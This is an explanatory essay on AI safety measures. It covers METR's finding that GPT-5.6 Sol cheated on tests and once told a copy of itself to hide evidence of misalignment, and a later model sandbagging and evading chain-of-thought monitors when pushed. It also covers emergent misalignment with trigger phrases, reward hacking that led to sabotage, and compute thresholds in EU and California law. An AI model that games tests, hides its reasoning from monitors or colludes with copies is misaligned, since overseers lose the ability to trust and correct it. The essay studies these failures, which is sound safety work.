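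Other assumptions may fail. One is that the human knows whether the proposed action is good, which is unlikely if the plan is too complicated for any person to follow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. They acknowledge that if there were others, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide for itself.

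The most serious difficulty is that the robot's objective must really be to serve the human. A robot that values only paperclips gains nothing from learning that people dislike its plan, unless their dislike affects the number of paperclips. The off-switch calculation shows why a machine with the right kind of objective would accept correction, but not how to train a machine to have that objective.

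### A model that cheated on its test

Developers of language models do not usually write down a complete objective for the finished model. They reward certain results in training, and the model may learn to get those results in ways they did not intend.

METR (2026) reported in June that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

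The model's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

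METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6.

All three figures describe the same model on the same set of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol made very good decisions if the objective is to produce work that the scoring program accepts, but much less impressive ones if it is to solve the task within the rules. This is Russell's Midas problem in a real system. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation that the model sometimes cheats.

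The test is weaker evidence about instrumental goals. Exploiting a scoring program is very different from gathering resources or resisting shutdown, and METR was mainly measuring the model's ability, not its aims. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR are more worrying because, in some, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

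METR found it partly reassuring that this behaviour was so easy to detect, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour in a test is therefore hard to interpret, and METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to rule out such evasion. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

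### Do models learn human values from human text?

A more hopeful argument is that language models acquire much of their ability from human writing, which is also full of human values. To predict stories well, a model has to learn what people want, what they resent and what they consider unfair. Developers then train it to play a helpful character. If ability and values come from the same source, we can infer little about the machines people are building from the possibility of a brilliant machine that only wants to count grains of sand.

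In principle, intelligence and goals can vary independently. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend this modest claim, then rely on a stronger one about how likely intelligence and goals are to diverge. The essay says this "switcheroo" exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Yudkowsky's huge space of possible minds doesn't establish that likelihood either, because developers don't pick a mind from it at random.

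Bostrom had similarly suggested that an AI copied directly from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. A language model learns from what people wrote, so it would inherit any motives less directly.

It is also less certain, because a model can know what people value without valuing it. Human writing includes swindlers and murderers as well as kind people, and a model that predicts text well can write any of these characters. Reinforcement learning may also reward a model for results that an honest assistant would not have obtained.

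GPT-5.6 Sol cheated even though it could write a good essay on why cheating is wrong, which is a reason not to rely on this inheritance. Its cheating is not clear evidence of an alien goal, because people cheat on tests too. A machine with entirely human motives could still be unsafe, especially if it were much more capable than the people supervising it.

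## Which safety measures rely on human-likeness, and which on counting computation?

Developers cannot rely on a model to adopt human values from its training text, so they use other safety measures. Two of these depend on models resembling people in some respect. Developers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and they train it to keep the character of a decent assistant. Legislators in Europe and California instead place extra duties on developers when training a model takes more than a fixed number of operations, regardless of how human-like the model is.

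### Reading the chain of thought

A chain-of-thought monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads the reasoning a model writes before acting and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action or have a person review it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, gives two reasons why a model might reveal its plans in this reasoning.

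One reason a language model writes out its reasoning is that long calculations require it. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only as part of the text. Suppose a model has 80 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. A problem with 400 steps in sequence then takes at least five passes, and the model has to write something after each of the first four, using its chain of thought as a person uses scratch paper.

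The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning from habit, even on tasks they could do without it. A monitor can catch misbehaviour in this reasoning too, but models could lose the habit more easily than they could stop writing out reasoning they need.

Neither reason explains why people can read the notes, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Pretraining on human text makes this unlikely, at least at first, because the model tends to keep using words with their usual meanings.

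The notes can also reveal more than the answers. Reinforcement learning on outcomes scores only the final answer, so it does not train the reasoning to look harmless. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) measured the benefit of reading the reasoning of a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, while one that saw only the model's actions caught 60 per cent.

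Developers could lose this advantage without meaning to. Korbak and colleagues describe four ways it might happen:

- More reinforcement learning on outcomes could make the notes drift away from readable language, as R1-Zero's did.
- Developers may train the reasoning directly, for example to be shorter or more polite. When Baker and colleagues penalised their model for writing that it meant to cheat, it often went on cheating and stopped writing so.
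- Training the answers to look good may affect the notes as well, because the same weights produce both.
- New designs may let a model reason in internal numbers instead of words.

OpenAI reported a decline in monitorability when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks.

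These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to, not what it does unprompted. OpenAI also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That is encouraging, but if the flagging system relies partly on written reasoning, a model that reveals less will receive fewer flags even if it behaves no better. METR had raised a similar concern when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

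OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that take little reasoning. If so, Astra writes out less of its reasoning than before but still needs to write it out on harder tasks. However, the documentation also reports significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths, not just the short ones.

A change of design could also remove the need to write out intermediate steps. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which send a token through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Looping the 80-layer model five times would let it complete all 400 steps without writing anything in between. Several safety experts were more alarmed by the precedent than by the effect on Astra, since other companies might adopt the technique and take it further. Daniel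 Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Both men helped write the 2025 paper, which asked developers to consider monitorability when choosing a new design.

A standard would need a measurement, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model grade each chain of thought for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A chain of thought written in a private code would fail on legibility, and a readable one that skips the decisive step would fail on coverage. A false account could still pass on both if it were readable and complete.

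*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets two requirements for a company that wants to justify releasing a dangerous model mainly by monitoring its written reasoning. The company must show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, and it must keep that reasoning readable or train another model to translate it. The first requirement will get harder to meet if, as Korbak and colleagues expect, models do more complex reasoning internally as they improve. Some harmful actions may also need little reasoning in the first place.

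### Training a model to keep a human-like character

A monitor catches a bad plan after the model has written it. Developers would rather the model not make such plans at all. A pretrained model can play almost any character found in human writing, so they train it to stay one honest and helpful assistant.

Developers can't write a training example for every situation, so they depend on the model applying what it learns in one area to others. This may happen if character traits go together in the model as they do in human text. A person who is honest about medicine is usually honest about money too, so examples of honest medical advice may also improve what the model says about mortgages.

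Bad behaviour can spread in the same way, as Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent.

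Betley and colleagues used controls to narrow down the cause. A model they trained on secure code stayed normal. Another stayed almost entirely normal when they trained it on the same flawed code but changed the users' requests to ask for insecure code for a security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the hostile answers, which appeared when the assistant in the training examples inserted the flaws without being asked. The model that gave these answers still refused most harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training. In another version, the assistant wrote flawed code only when a trigger phrase was present, and the model's hostile answers also appeared mainly with the trigger, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found little wrong.

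Later work explains this by the characters a model learns in pretraining. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a network starts with a 99 per cent probability that its assistant is helpful and a 1 per cent probability that it is malicious. A helpful assistant would insert a security flaw 2 per cent of the time, and a malicious one 80 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, one flawed example raises the probability of "malicious" to 29 per cent, and a second raises it to 94 per cent. If the user has asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it, so the examples leave the probabilities unchanged, which matches the result of the security-class control.

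In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found evidence inside the network that fits this account. They split the network's activity into separate patterns and looked for those that grew stronger after the harmful fine-tuning. The most important one was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made a normal model give harmful answers, and suppressing it made a model that had been through the fine-tuning behave better. A few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

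The same thing can happen without anyone choosing bad examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave elsewhere, trying to sabotage code for safety research in 12 per cent of tests. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in conversation but left much of the misbehaviour in longer tasks. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent because, as with the security class, permission changed what the act implied about the character.

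Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), also at Anthropic, generalise the account in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their view, pretraining teaches a network many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them. They leave open how much of a model's behaviour that character explains.

The account has gaps. If the calculation above described the network, 6,000 flawed examples would make it virtually certain that the assistant was malicious, yet at least four in five of the network's answers to the selected questions were not hostile. The account also doesn't explain why the examples would suggest malice instead of incompetence, since many people write insecure code by accident.

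Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why some questions bring out much worse answers than others. They could predict how well aligned a network's answers would be after harmful fine-tuning from its activity on each question beforehand. So the outcome depends partly on the network's existing associations with a question, which a single change of character does not explain. They also varied the training schedule, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better behaved elsewhere, and found no strong case of one.

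The results support character training, but they also show that a few thousand examples of one bad habit can undo it, changing a model's behaviour well outside that habit. All these experiments started from models whose characters came from human text. If reinforcement learning becomes most of a model's training, its behaviour may depend less on any character that people would recognise, and the effects of good examples may then spread less predictably.

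### Legal thresholds on training computation

Legislators have used training computation to decide which models to regulate. They needed a rule that did not depend on a model's reasoning or character, and nobody can calculate a general score for intelligence. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). California's 2025 law SB 53 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

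| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| What counts | Computation that adds to the model's ability before release, including fine-tuning | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| Duties above the line | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from attack | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents |
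| Extra duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | None | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, use outside assessors or explain the approach to them, send the state summaries of risks from internal use |

The European computation threshold is only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than its total computation suggests, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

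Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training text can estimate its total, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to *Neu*, an article in the German trade press. The model used nearly four times the European threshold but well under the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ operations. To reach the Californian threshold, Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens.

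#### Why legislators chose computation

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training computation an imperfect proxy for ability but the most suitable one at present. Training computation combines model size and the amount of data in a single number that developers can easily estimate. The Commission considers it infeasible to list all the abilities that make a model general-purpose, so it also uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a guide to which models count as general-purpose.

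Developers can also estimate the total computation before training, whereas they can test a model's abilities only once it exists. They have to reserve chips before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to make this estimate before they start, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to exceed the threshold.

A large run is also hard to hide. Under the Commission's other method, a developer estimates a run's computation by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reach. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, working at half their top speed, more than three weeks. Chip suppliers and data-centre operators would know about such a run, even if they did not know what it was for. California's law requires officials reviewing its definitions to consider whether people outside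 the company can verify that a model is covered.

High thresholds also exempt small companies. An analysis by the California Legislature quotes supporters of the bill arguing that it would apply only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

The count is approximate, though. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵ and exceeded the 10²⁵ threshold.

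#### What weakens the link with ability

Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²³ in 2026, far below the threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, creates a wider gap. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer must count the computation used to generate the training text, unless the text is public, but not the computation used to train the large model. For example, if a model with 400 billion parameters generates 2 trillion tokens of non-public text, at two operations per parameter per token, a developer who trains a 20-billion-parameter model on that text must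 add 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations to the small model's total.

| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Writing the training text | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the small model | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Total that counts | 1.84 × 10²⁴ |

The small model stays below a fifth of the threshold, although it may have gained much of the ability of a model well above the threshold. California's definition does not mention distillation.

The totals also exclude the computation a model uses to answer questions. R1-Zero's results improved when it answered each question 64 times, but the extra answers added nothing to its training total. A user with a large budget can therefore get better results from a model below the threshold than its training total would suggest. Both laws do count the computation used for reinforcement learning.

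#### Should the line move up or down?

Most of the pressure in Europe has been to raise the computation threshold. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission listed a review among its 2026 priorities, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

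The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the changes did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models. The official text of Article 51 as of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. In 2025, the Commission set the guide figure for general-purpose models higher than in its draft because the draft had relied partly on small research models. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

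Whether a computation threshold should be raised or lowered over time depends on its purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so its threshold should rise as the leading models use more computation. But a model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous even when better models exist. Better algorithms make it possible to build such a model with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

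### How the measures depend on one another

Monitoring and character training weaken if training moves models away from human patterns, and computation thresholds weaken if training computation becomes a worse guide to ability. Either change can happen without the other. A huge model that reasons in internal numbers would be far above both legal thresholds, but its developer could not read its reasoning. A small model distilled from a larger one's written reasoning might fall below both thresholds and still reason in readable English, which would help a developer that chose to monitor it.

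One safety measure can cover what another misses. The legal total counts only the computation used in training, but when a model uses computation at answer time to write out its reasoning, a monitor can read that reasoning. A looped transformer would do some of this computation without writing it out, so neither measure would cover it.

The laws rely on monitoring once a model is in use. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include a model using deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, if this seriously increases the risk of catastrophe. Deception does not count if it occurs in a test designed to bring it out, which appears to exempt OpenAI's findings about Astra's behaviour under instruction. Outside such tests, developers must notice the deception before they can report it, and they often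 look for evidence in the model's chain of thought.
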